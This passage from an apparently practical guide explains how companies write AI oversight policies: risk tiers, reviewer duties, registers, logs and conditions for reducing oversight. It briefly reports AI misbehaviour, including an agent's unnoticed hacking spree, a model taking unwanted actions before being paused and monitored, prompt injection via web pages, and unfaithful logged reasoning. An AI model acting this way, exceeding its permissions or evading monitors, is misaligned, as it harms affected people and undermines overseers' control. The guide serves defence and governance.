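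Limits can make reviews unnecessary. Suppose the insurer releases each software change to a few customers first and reverses it automatically if something breaks, which cuts the average loss from a failure from £200,000 to £10,000. A review then prevents only £60 of losses and is no longer worth its £150 cost. The insurer should therefore set the limits before it calculates how many reviewers it needs.

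But an agent can make a serious mistake without exceeding any limit, for example by paying the right total to the wrong employees. Limits can also fail. Lee and Lim point to the July 2026 incident in which an agent from the AI developer OpenAI went on a hacking spree that the company did not notice for days. They want systems to detect when an AI crosses a boundary, contain the damage and switch to a safe fallback.

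*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects fully autonomous agents altogether, defining them as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They are the highest of the paper's five levels. At the fourth level, an agent chooses which of its developers' functions to use, when and how. Up to that level, developers control what code the agent can access and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code can cause security breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

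Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product descriptions to see how AI autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

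Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error and help researchers understand human intelligence. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and say it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. They favour semi-autonomous agents, whose risks depend on the task and on how people are involved.

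They reason about risks in their review but don't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also find that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, so "no clear benefit" may be too strong. But the case against removing all constraints doesn't depend on an exact accident rate, because a company that can't foresee what an agent will do also can't estimate its largest possible loss.

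Their proposal would not restrict most company agents. An agent that resets passwords without an engineer isn't fully autonomous by their definition if it can use only the functions its developers gave it. A company could adopt their position by requiring that any code an agent writes and runs itself stay in a closed environment whose limits the agent cannot change. The company would still need to decide how to supervise its other agents, since even an agent with a fixed set of tools can pay the wrong supplier.

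## Writing the policy

Once a company knows how much oversight its projects need, it has to write the rules down so that the next project team doesn't have to work them out again. ICAEW distinguishes a policy from the procedures that support it, which give staff step-by-step instructions. The appliance retailer's policy would include the rule "a supervisor approves refunds above $200", while a procedure would explain how to use the approval screen. A manager can update the procedure without going back to the directors.

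Many companies seem to adopt AI faster than they write rules for it. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. TechTarget doesn't give the sample size or define "mature", and Deloitte sells advice on AI governance. The share of companies with a written policy may be higher than 21%, since a company could have one and still consider its governance immature.

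Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. A manager at a national government ministry told them that 94% of staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. The figure comes from one person and covers one ministry, but an organisation in that position has to write rules for tools its staff already use.

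### What ISO and NIST ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI in an organisation of any size. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it without changes. Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish an AI policy that:

- suits the organisation's purpose
- provides a framework for setting AI objectives
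- includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements
- includes a commitment to keep improving how the organisation manages AI.

The organisation must also document the policy, refer to other policies where relevant, communicate it to staff and make it available to outsiders as appropriate.

A company could meet every requirement in clause 5.2 without mentioning human oversight. Annex A of the standard lists further controls, such as reviewing the policy at planned intervals, defining roles, giving people a way to report concerns, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. A company must justify leaving out any of these controls.

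The guidance in Annex B advises organisations to decide at which stages people should oversee a system, and gives the example of reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. Annex B mostly uses "should", which in ISO standards marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have only a vague rule about who checks its refund agent.

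The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more direct about people's roles in its voluntary risk framework. It says in the *AI RMF Core* (2023) that an organisation should have policies and procedures that define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI and in overseeing it (Govern 3.2). The organisation should also define, assess and document its human oversight processes in line with its own policies (Map 3.5).

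In the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it, and setting proficiency standards for each group. At the retailer, an employee who passes requests to the refund agent to clear a backlog is a user, and the supervisor who checks the agent's decisions is an overseer. If one person does both jobs, she has a reason to approve whatever clears the backlog.

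Under Map 3.5, the organisation also has to assess its oversight process, as well as describe it. The playbook entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*, suggests evaluating whether oversight practices are valid and reliable, and retesting them after extensive changes. The retailer could test its oversight by planting errors among the refund decisions. NIST is revising the framework, so a company that cites it should state which version.

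Neither the ISO standard nor NIST's framework specifies how long a reviewer needs or which decisions a person must make. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that knowing oversight matters doesn't determine what form it should take, who should do it or at which stage. The company has to decide those things in its own policy.

### The parts of the document

The table lists the parts of the policy in a workable order, with a sample clause the retailer might use for each. The stance, the tiers and the reviewers' duties need more explanation, so they are covered later.

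| Part | What it must settle | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and definitions | Which people, tools and uses the policy covers, and what its terms mean | "This policy covers all AI that we use for work, including chatbots on personal accounts. 'Approve' means that a person says yes before anything takes effect." |
| 2. Stance | What the company wants from AI and which errors it will accept | See below |
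| 3. Prohibited uses | What nobody may approve | "No AI system may dismiss an employee." |
| 4. Risk tiers | The minimum oversight for each level of risk | "If two tiers seem to fit, the higher one applies." |
| 5. Approvals | Who can approve each tier, and who settles disagreements | "Project owners cannot approve their own high-tier projects." |
| 6. Reviewers' duties | What reviewers read, what they can do and what they record | See below |
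| 7. Bought-in systems | What the company checks before using a supplier's AI | "Nobody switches on a new AI feature until it has an owner and a tier." |
| 8. Exceptions | Who can suspend a rule, and for how long | "Every exception ends within 30 days." |
| 9. Incidents | Who stops the system, whom they tell and who restarts it | "Any employee may pause the refund agent. The project owner and risk manager must agree before anyone restarts it." |
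| 10. Training | What people must be able to do before they use or review AI | "New supervisors take a test with planted errors before they review refunds." |
| 11. Review date | Who reviews the policy, when, and what triggers an early review | "The operations director reviews this policy every June, and within a month of any relevant change in the law." |

The stance should be short, but specific enough to settle an argument. "We are committed to responsible, human-centred AI" would not help if a manager wanted the refund agent to send refusals without review, because the manager could reply that customers like fast answers. The retailer could write:

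> We use AI to answer customers faster and to save our staff repetitive work. In return, we accept up to $2,500 a month in wrongly paid refunds. We do not accept the same risk when someone else would bear the loss, so a person decides before we refuse anyone a refund or a job. We follow the laws of the places where our customers live, and we use our mistakes to improve these rules.

Whoever approves the agent can compare the $2,500 with the $1,600 it is expected to lose in an ordinary month. ICAEW recommends that management set tolerances like this one, while the board reviews the risk levels and sets the company's overall risk appetite. The last sentence covers the two commitments in clause 5.2.

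A use belongs on the prohibited list only if nobody in the company can approve it. If the finance director can allow it, the company should list it under approvals, since staff who see exceptions made to one prohibition may take the others less seriously. The retailer might ban staff from entering customers' card numbers into a chatbot, and ban giving any single agent unrestricted access to its systems.

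The tiers come from the company's assessment of risk. The retailer might use three:

| Tier | When it applies | Minimum oversight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An error costs little, and the user can correct it | The user checks the output before using it | Drafting product descriptions |
| Medium | An error could cost the retailer money or delay a customer, but the high tier doesn't apply | The software enforces limits, and a named person monitors the system daily, can stop it and checks a weekly sample | Paying refunds of up to $200; planning delivery routes |
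| High | An error could cost a customer money or a person a job, or a single payment could exceed $200 | A person approves each decision before it takes effect | Refusing refunds; paying larger refunds; rejecting job applicants |

The refund agent falls into two tiers because it makes small payments by itself but needs a person's approval to refuse a customer. Route planning is only medium tier but is mission critical, so the policy should require a tested fallback for every mission-critical project, whatever its tier. The policy should also state that if the law requires more oversight than a project's tier does, the law takes priority.

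A company that buys an AI system needs rules for the contract and for later changes to the system. IMDA advises companies to state in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider whether the project is within their risk tolerance if there are gaps. If a supplier can't provide adequate security features or logs of what its agent did, the company could keep the agent away from sensitive data or choose another product. The retailer could also require two weeks' notice before the supplier changes the model behind the refund agent, so staff have time to test the new version on old requests.

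A company can easily grant an exception and then forget about it. Suppose two refund supervisors fall ill in mid-December, and the operations director lets the agent pay up to $400 without approval until the end of the month. The written exception should state the rule it suspends, the reason, the substitute safeguard (perhaps the accounts team checks 20 payments a day), who approved it and when it ends. An engineer should set the limit to return to $200 automatically on 1 January. If someone asks to renew an exception for a second time, the director should either change the policy or refuse.

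ISO's guidance states that an AI policy should include a process for exceptions, but it doesn't mention end dates for them. Without an end date, the retailer could still be using its Christmas limit in July.

The policy should make it easier to pause a system during an incident than to restart it. An employee who pauses the refund agent by mistake delays some refunds for a few hours, but one who waits for permission may let it make hundreds of wrong payments. If the incident involves the route planner, the policy should tell staff to switch to the fallback. ICAEW also wants companies to prepare contract terms on liability and plans for communicating with outsiders and their own lawyers.

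Managers sometimes don't want to hear about an incident. Annex A of the ISO standard includes a process for reporting concerns about AI. The guidance recommends letting people report confidentially or anonymously and protecting them from reprisals. A supervisor who thinks her manager is hiding the agent's mistakes could then report them to someone else.

Users and reviewers need different training. Prégent and Grinbaum designed three-hour sessions with separate versions for people who review AI projects and people who build them. The sessions start with 30 minutes of theory. Participants then spend 90 minutes on a realistic case in groups of up to seven, and the groups compare their answers afterward. The retailer could use past refund decisions as cases.

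ISO's guidance assigns reviewing the policy to a role that management has approved. It lists changes in the business, the law and the technology as reasons to revise the policy. The retailer should name that role in the document, because "we will review this policy regularly" doesn't make anyone responsible for the review.

### Rewriting the sentence on human review

AI policies, contracts and suppliers' documents often include the sentence "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review", according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Even when true, this sentence doesn't establish who reviews the output, what that person sees, how much time they have, whether they understand the system's limitations or whether they can reject the output without penalty.

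For the refund agent, the retailer could replace it with this:

> The duty supervisor decides every case in which the refund agent proposes to refuse a request or pay more than $200. The supervisor sees the customer's message and photograph, the order history, and the agent's proposal with its reasons. We allow six minutes for a typical case, but the supervisor may take longer. The supervisor can approve, change or reject the proposal without asking a manager, and rejections do not count against speed targets. The payment system takes no action on the case until the supervisor decides. It then records the material shown, the decision, the reason and the time taken, and we keep the record for two years.

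The longer version commits the retailer to a workload it can check against the rota. Suppose that each month the agent proposes 300 refusals and 100 payments above $200. At six minutes each, the 400 cases take 40 hours, or about two hours every working day. If the rota gives the supervisor only one hour a day, she has three minutes for each case, and the retailer isn't following its own policy.

Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. To limit those risks, the retailer could store a link to each customer's photograph instead of a second copy, as long as it keeps the original for the same two years. According to Mondaq's analysis, the evidence should also be proportionate to the risk, so nobody needs to keep a formal record of every email that AI helped to write.

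### Stated control, operating control and evidence

Even a well-written clause is only a promise. Mondaq's analysis separates three things that companies commonly call a "control":

- The stated control is what the policy or contract says should happen.
- The operating control is the mechanism that makes it happen, such as a block in the software, a trained reviewer and enough time.
- The evidence is the record showing that the mechanism worked in a particular case or over a period.

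Auditors have long made a similar distinction between how a company designs a control, whether it has introduced the control and whether the control works in practice. According to Mondaq's analysis, companies take each step as proof of the next. Managers assume that a review exists because the policy describes it, and that it happened because somebody ticked a box.

The retailer could have any one of these without the others. If the agent's account can pay $900 without approval, the clause about the supervisor is only a stated control. If the supervisor reviews every case carefully but the software saves no record, the retailer has an operating control but no evidence, which was Uber's problem in the Dutch court. If the log contains 400 approvals from the supervisor's account, each made in four seconds, the retailer has complete records, but the supervisor barely reviewed the cases.

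The retailer therefore needs a different check for each. A manager can read the clause and see whether it names the reviewer. An engineer can try to make the agent pay a $900 refund without approval in a test environment. Someone from outside the customer service team can pull 25 records at random and check that each includes the material shown, the decision and the reason. If one record in ten were incomplete, a sample of 25 would have about a 93% chance of including at least one incomplete record.

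Mondaq's analysis also divides a working control into eight elements. The table applies them to the retailer's clause.

| Element | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent proposes a refusal or a payment above $200 |
| Actor | The duty supervisor |
| Information | The customer's message and photograph, the order history, and the agent's proposal and reasons |
| Authority | The supervisor can approve, change or reject without penalty |
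| Timing | Before the payment or refusal goes out |
| Evidence | A record of the material, decision, reason and time taken |
| Response | Not in the clause |
| Feedback | Not in the clause |

The last two rows show a gap in the rewritten clause. The supervisor can reject a bad proposal, but the agent may make the same mistake an hour later. The retailer could add: "If the supervisor rejects three proposals for the same reason in one day, she pauses the agent. The engineer reviews all rejections every month and reports what has changed." ICAEW similarly advises companies to log overrides, review them and use them to improve the system.

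The policy should also say which changes to a project require a new assessment, because a change to the model, the data or the agent's autonomy could make the original approval out of date. Otherwise, even a careful supervisor could be following rules that the retailer wrote for an earlier version of the agent.

### Who does what

PwC Singapore has published, through IMDA, how it divides responsibility for the application that drafts sections of its internal reports. The table shows this division next to a possible one for the refund agent.

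| Role | PwC Singapore's report drafting | The retailer's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The published division covers only the roles below | Approves the policy and the overall risk appetite |
| Project owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate and is accountable for responsible use and suitable oversight | The head of customer service proposes the tier and gives supervisors two hours a day for reviews |
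| Risk or legal staff | Help to assess risk, security and compliance, and advise on controls over models, access and data | The risk manager checks the tier and can block the launch |
| Builders | Design and maintain the application, watch for changes in the underlying model and manage updates | The engineer enforces the $200 limit and cannot change it alone |
| Reviewers | Check drafts for accuracy, completeness and consistency with established methods, then refine and approve them | The supervisors decide cases and report recurring mistakes |

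PwC makes builders, not users, responsible for noticing when the underlying model changes. This helps because a specialist who reads one draft a week could easily miss a gradual decline in quality. PwC also tells reviewers that AI-generated text is a first draft to support their professional judgement, so they should expect to change it.

IMDA's description doesn't settle what happens if the owner and the risk team disagree. The risk team "advises", which suggests the owner could go ahead anyway. This may be acceptable for an internal draft that a specialist will rewrite. For an agent that pays out money, the retailer should give the risk manager a veto that only the operations director can overrule, giving written reasons.

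PwC's builders also monitor the application they built. In its playbook, NIST suggests that companies put development and testing under separate managers, so that testers can challenge the developers. The retailer could have its engineer monitor the refund agent every day, but ask someone who reports to the risk manager to run the planted-error tests.

The policy should assign each job to a role, and the project's file should name the person in that role. That person isn't responsible for everything that goes wrong. For example, if the head of customer service halves the supervisor's review time and the supervisor misses errors as a result, the head of customer service is accountable for them.

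Leaders keep some responsibilities themselves. Under NIST's framework, executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the residual risk. When a supervisor approves refunds, that doesn't count as accepting the residual risk for the company.

### What companies' published stances leave open

Companies have published several practical rules for overseeing their agents. Most of the examples here come from IMDA's case studies, which are presumably less detailed than the companies' internal policies. Even so, the gaps in the case studies show what another company would have to add before copying the rules.

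OCBC, the parent of Bank of Singapore, uses AI agents to help document clients' wealth, but doesn't let them decide on credit, risk or whether to accept a client. Staff can apply this rule easily because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The account of this system mentions "designated human reviewers" at critical points, but doesn't specify their seniority, how much time they have or what they should do if the agent's draft conflicts with a client's documents.

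Tencent starts from the type of action. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, has these default rules:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, which then stays in force for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Allow, ask or refuse, depending on the rules set for the tool, with an extra check the first time the agent connects to a new server |

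With these defaults, an engineer doesn't have to decide from scratch which actions need approval. But the user or organisation can relax them for a lower-risk project, such as a prototype with no access to live systems. IMDA gives examples of lower-risk projects but doesn't say who decides what qualifies. If the engineer decides, he has a reason to call his project low-risk, because the approval requests interrupt him all day. A company that copies Tencent should have someone else confirm the rating, and should put an end date on approvals for commands.

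Stability Solutions, which makes software for verifying data, has different rules for internal and public agents. Its 26 internal agents work across almost the whole company and have wide access to information. Its first public agent, which answers questions about the company, launched with a separate, selected set of data. Employees also check messages from outsiders before the agent receives them, to filter out attempts to manipulate it. Stability expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but IMDA's account includes no measure for deciding when to do so.

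At the consultancy Cognizant, people must approve transactions by internal AI agents where legal, regulatory or ethical criteria call for it, and the company builds this requirement into the agents. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that Cognizant delegates more to agents as it comes to trust them. He didn't say what evidence would be enough to move a transaction from human approval to monitoring.

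Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI agent's authority should match the safeguards and skills that support it. They argue that more autonomy isn't inherently better, since too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They developed this idea from their 18 interviews and present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

The retailer's policy could include a condition for giving the agent more autonomy, such as: "The agent may pay up to $300 without approval once an expert has rechecked 300 of its proposals between $200 and $300 and found no more than three errors. The limit returns to $200 if a later check of the same size finds more than six." Supervisors would then know what the agent has to achieve, and managers couldn't raise the limit just because nobody had complained.

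### Two pages for a firm of twenty

A small firm has to make the same decisions as a large one, but one person may hold several roles, and the firm doesn't need a governance council or a 40-page document. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the amount of documentation can vary with an organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its people.

Suppose a British lettings agency with 20 employees uses AI to draft adverts and summarise meetings. It also wants an agent to answer tenants' repair requests and book tradespeople. The first page of its policy could read:

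1. This policy covers all AI that we use for work, including features in software we already have and chatbots on personal accounts.
2. We use AI to save time on routine work. A person here makes every decision about whether someone gets or keeps a home.
3. Nobody may use AI to reject a tenant or end a tenancy, or enter a tenant's bank details or identity documents into a chatbot.
4. You may use approved tools for adverts, emails and meeting notes without asking. Check the text before you send it. Every other use is higher-risk, and a named person must be able to stop the system.
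5. The managing director approves higher-risk uses in writing.
6. The repairs agent may book jobs costing up to £150. It passes dearer jobs, refusals and anything involving gas, heating, water leaks or safety to the property manager. She reads the tenant's full message, takes the time she needs, and can overrule the agent. The system saves her decision and reason.
7. Ask the office manager before you switch on a new AI feature or buy an AI tool.
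8. Only the managing director can make an exception. It lasts for 30 days at most.
9. If the agent does something wrong, pause it, tell the property manager and phone any tenant affected. Nobody will get into trouble for pausing it.
10. Before you use the agent or review its work, spend an hour with the property manager on its past mistakes.
11. The managing director reviews this policy every January, and whenever we give an AI system permission to do something new.

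If the agency receives 60 repair requests a week and the agent passes 15 of them to the property manager, she needs about an hour a week to handle them at four minutes each. Urgent cases can't wait for that hour, so the agent must alert her immediately, or a deputy when she is away.

The agency has no risk department, and the property manager both owns the project and reviews the agent's work. To get a second opinion, the agency could ask its bookkeeper to check ten of the agent's bookings each month against the tenants' messages and the invoices. The managing director could also pay a solicitor for an hour or two to check the policy before the agent starts work.

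The second page lists each of the agency's AI projects with its owner, reviewer, limits and the end date of any exception. Staff can update this page when a project changes without changing the rules on the first page.

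## Recording each decision and revising it

The list of projects on the second page of the lettings agency's policy is a small AI register. A company with more projects also needs an oversight record for each important project, and logs of what its systems and reviewers did. Someone who inherits a project can find it in the register, read in the oversight record why a person is supposed to approve each decision, and check in the logs whether that happens.

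### Three records and how they connect

| Record | What it covers | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| AI register | Every AI project, with one line each | Reference number; purpose; owner; supplier; model version; data used; systems that depend on it; risk ratings; oversight arrangement; status (on trial, in use, paused or retired); last test; next review; link to the oversight record |
| Oversight record | One project | Ratings; legal minimum; what the system can do; position on the spectrum; approval points; reviewer; reasons; fallback; evidence; residual risk; approver; review date |
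| Logs | One case or one change to the settings | For the system: time, version, input, output, data and tools used, actions taken or blocked. For the reviewer: name, material shown, times of opening and deciding, decision, reason. For the settings: who changed a limit or permission, and its old and new values |

The reference number links the register, the oversight record and the log. If every log entry includes that number and the version of the oversight record in force that day, an investigator can start from one rejected job applicant and find the rules that applied to her. The company should keep retired projects in the register, because complaints can arrive after it has switched a system off.

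MAS will expect financial institutions to keep an inventory of this kind. It should include the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable, The Straits Times reported. The November 2025 draft had a longer list, which included dependencies, validation status and links to documents, according to Mondaq. A company that buys its AI often can't describe the training data. It should then write "not disclosed by the supplier", since a blank could also mean that nobody asked. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes an industry handbook with a method for building an inventory and case studies from financial institutions.

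UK public bodies publish part of their records. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The standard is now mandatory for certain government organisations and tools and recommended for the wider public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The government has revised the template several times, but it asked for details of "the decision and human oversight" even in the first version, as Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) explained.

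A private company can copy some of the standard's practices. The accountable owner should ideally be responsible for the tool's daily use, and is usually not the person delivering the project. The contact address belongs to a team, so it still works after an employee leaves. Staff start the record while designing the tool, when they can still get answers from the supplier.

IMDA advises companies to give priority to logging high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes. It also suggests separately monitoring an agent's exchanges with users, its use of tools and its reasoning, so that staff can locate a fault. In a test by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the form didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant, or assumed it had to include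 everything it had received. The testers could then write more specific instructions. However, IMDA warns that an agent's logged reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

IMDA also wants companies to prevent anyone from deleting the record of an agent's failures. This can conflict with privacy law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data. The company can keep the logs for a fixed period, prevent the project team from deleting anything during that time, and have the software erase the logs afterwards. In the EU, deployers of high-risk AI will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

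### A completed oversight record

The British insurer that screens job applicants with AI receives 2,400 applications a year, and the tool proposes rejecting 1,800 of them. The rest go to hiring managers, who decide whom to interview. The insurer's oversight record could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | HR-07, version 2. Replaces the version for the trial. |
| Owner | Daniel Reeve, head of recruitment |
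| Purpose | Compare applications with the criteria for each job, so that every applicant hears from us within ten working days |
| System | Bought from a supplier; model version 4.2; our criteria last changed on 12 October 2026 |
| Ratings | Importance to the firm: low. Recruitment can wait 30 days, and the tool takes three days to restore. Effect on people: high. Not mission critical. |
| Effects on people | A wrong rejection can cost someone a job, and the applicant is unlikely to learn why. People with career breaks seem more exposed. Foreseeable misuse: managers could use the scores to rank existing staff. |
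| Legal minimum | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: meaningful human involvement in each rejection, or the safeguards for automated decisions. We have chosen human involvement. |
| What the tool can do | Read applications and save a proposal with reasons. It cannot send messages, change applications, open staff files or search the web. |
| Position on the spectrum | Human-in-the-loop |
| Approval points | A recruiter decides before any rejection goes out. If the application shows a career break, a second recruiter decides separately, and either can stop the rejection. If nobody decides within three working days, the case goes to the deputy and stays open. |
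| Reviewers | Laura Finch; deputy, Owen Pryce. They read the application before the tool's reasons, have ten minutes for a typical case, and can overrule the tool without asking a manager. They need 31 hours a month between them. |
| Checks on the pattern | An analyst compares rejection rates between groups each month. The compliance officer reads 20 cases each quarter. |
| Reasons | A review costs £5 and saves us about £3. We review every rejection anyway because of the harm to applicants. We considered checking a sample, but then nobody would have been involved in the unchecked rejections. |
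| Fallback | The same recruiters screen by hand, which takes 83 hours a month. We tested this from 21 to 25 September 2026 and can keep it up for four weeks. |
| Evidence | An expert rechecked 400 proposed rejections and found 20 wrong: 9 of the 100 with a career break and 11 of the other 300. Recruiters caught 60 of 100 planted errors (95% range: 50% to 69%). |
| Residual risk | About 36 wrong rejections a year, before counting the second recruiter's check. Any applicant can ask for another look. |
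| Condition | Retrain the recruiters and repeat the test by 1 March 2027. If they catch fewer than half the errors, we stop using the tool. |
| Approver | Ruth Keller, chief operating officer, with the risk manager's agreement, on 2 November 2026 |
| Review date | 3 May 2027, or earlier if an event reopens the decision |

The residual risk is the 1,800 proposed rejections multiplied by the 5% error rate and the 40% of errors that recruiters miss. If the entry had been only "Residual risk: low", Keller would not have known from it that she was accepting about three wrong rejections a month.

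The entry on effects covers much of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires in an AI impact assessment. An organisation has to assess and document the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. For a project like this one, the full assessment would run to several pages, and the oversight record would summarise and link to it.

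Listing what an AI tool can't do helps people notice when that changes. Workday, which makes human resources and finance software, uses its own agents to support recruitment. According to IMDA, Workday tells users in factsheets that the agents cannot make hiring decisions or initiate changes to workers' records.

The record includes three kinds of overseer because a recruiter who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, Finch does real-time oversight of single outputs, the analyst does systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many tasks, and the compliance officer does compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. If the insurer had named only Finch, nobody would have had the job of comparing applicants with and without career breaks.

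### Events that reopen a decision

A review in May comes too late for an applicant rejected in December because of a faulty update. The insurer therefore needs a list of events that reopen the decision immediately and, for each event, someone who is likely to notice it.

| Event | Example for the screening tool | Who reports it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces version 4.2 | Engineer | Error rate on the 400 rechecked applications and a fresh set |
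| New tool or data source | The tool starts reading applicants' public profiles | Engineer | Permissions, privacy and legal minimum |
| Wider use | Proposed rejections double to 300 a month | Owner | Reviewers' time, which would rise to about 62 hours |
| Supplier's change | The product no longer gives reasons for its proposals | Purchasing | What the reviewer sees; the contract |
| Incident | The tool proposes rejecting everyone from one college | Any employee | The cause, earlier rejections and whether to pause |
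| Poor reviewer tests | Recruiters catch 40 of 100 planted errors | Whoever runs the test | Workload, training and whether to continue |
| Change in law | The ICO finalises its guidance | Legal adviser | Legal minimum and evidence |

IMDA groups the changes that trigger a review into technical, environmental, performance and regulatory ones. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt (the instructions to the model). Updating the model or adjusting its autonomy may need a full governance review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

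This saves time, but the type of change doesn't reliably predict its effect. If someone adds "prefer continuous employment" to the screening tool's prompt, the tool may reject far more people who took time off to raise children. The insurer should treat any change to the criteria as major, however short.

A series of small changes can also go unreviewed. If the owner raises the pass mark by one point a week for ten weeks, each version differs little from the one before, but the tenth may reject hundreds more people a year than the one Keller approved. Reviewers should compare each new version with the last approved one.

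### When an agent outgrows its approval

Suppose in January an engineer lets the screening tool email applicants to ask for missing documents. In March the tool gets access to the interview calendar, and in April it gets web search to look up former employers. Recruiters still decide every rejection, so the register still correctly lists the project as human-in-the-loop.

But Keller accepted the risk on the understanding that a wrong output had no effect until a recruiter acted on it. The tool can now tell an applicant that the job is no longer open, or email one applicant's details to another, before any recruiter sees the message. An attacker could also plant instructions on a web page that the tool reads. The signed approval was for an earlier version of the tool, and Keller never considered the one now running.

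The engineer may have seen no harm in any one of these permissions, since the danger comes from combining them. A permission can also expand without the insurer doing anything, for example when a supplier adds a "send" function to a program the tool already uses.

An approval should cover only the actions listed in the oversight record. Every night, the insurer's software could compare the tool's actual permissions with that list and pause the tool if they differ.

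An agent may reveal data that a user isn't permitted to see, so the insurer should test permissions too. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of data, such as property and finance. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually moved the conversation towards data those accounts weren't allowed to see. They then compared the agent's answers with the ones it gave authorised users. The insurer could run a smaller version of this test whenever it gives an agent access to new data.

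### Moving a project to less oversight, and back

The insurer reviews each refund above £125. Suppose a new version of its refund agent seems more accurate, and the insurer is considering letting it pay refunds of £125 to £300 by itself. There are about 500 of these a month, and a wrong one costs £200 on average. A review costs £1.50 and catches 60% of errors, so reviewing every refund stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below 1.25% (£1.50 divided by 60% of £200). The old version's rate was 2%. To find out whether the new one is good enough, the insurer could take these steps:

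1. For three months, the agent makes proposals while staff decide the same 1,500 refunds without seeing them.
2. An expert settles every disagreement, and rechecks 100 cases where the agent and the staff agreed, because both may be wrong.
3. The agent passes if it made no more than 11 errors.
4. The finance director, who accepts the residual risk, signs a new version of the oversight record.
5. The agent starts paying these refunds, and a reviewer checks one in five on the same day.

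The insurer should set the pass mark before the trial so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. An agent with a true error rate of 1.25% would pass this trial less than 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 90% of the time. A shorter trial of 240 refunds with no errors allowed would give similar protection and take only two weeks, but the agent with the 0.5% rate would fail it about 70% of the time, and the insurer would keep paying for reviews it didn't need. If the expert finds even one error among the 100 agreed cases, there may be about 15 in the whole trial, so the insurer should recheck more of them before it decides.

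No matter how good the screening tool's results were, the insurer would also need the UK's safeguards for automated decisions in place before it stopped involving a recruiter in each rejection.

A company can also expand an agent's use in stages. Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase it began setting up central logging and a way to approve such connections. It then started extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. According to IMDA, the agency also lets users run agents in a sandbox, where some commands no longer need approval. Users approve less there because the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do. IMDA's account doesn't include the results required to move from one stage to the next, so an organisation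 that copies the stages has to set its own requirements.

Restoring oversight should be quicker than reducing it. The refund supervisor should be able to restore the £125 limit without a trial or a director's signature, and the oversight record should state when she must. If she checks 100 of these refunds a month, the rule could be to restore the limit when she finds three errors in a month. She would find that many by chance in about one month in 70 if the true error rate were 0.5%, and in almost nine months out of ten if it were 5%. The insurer also has to keep enough trained staff, because restoring the limit would add 400 reviews a month, or 20 hours' work at three minutes each.

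OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that can work by itself for long periods, then restored access with more supervision. OpenAI paused access because the model, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. The company turned these failures into new tests, trained the model further, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the session.

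OpenAI then recreated a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is the company's own account and gives no catch rate, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. Most deployers can't retrain a model, but they can likewise pause access, turn each failure into a test, run the tests with the new safeguards, and then restore access to a few users first.

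### What an auditor or a court would ask to see

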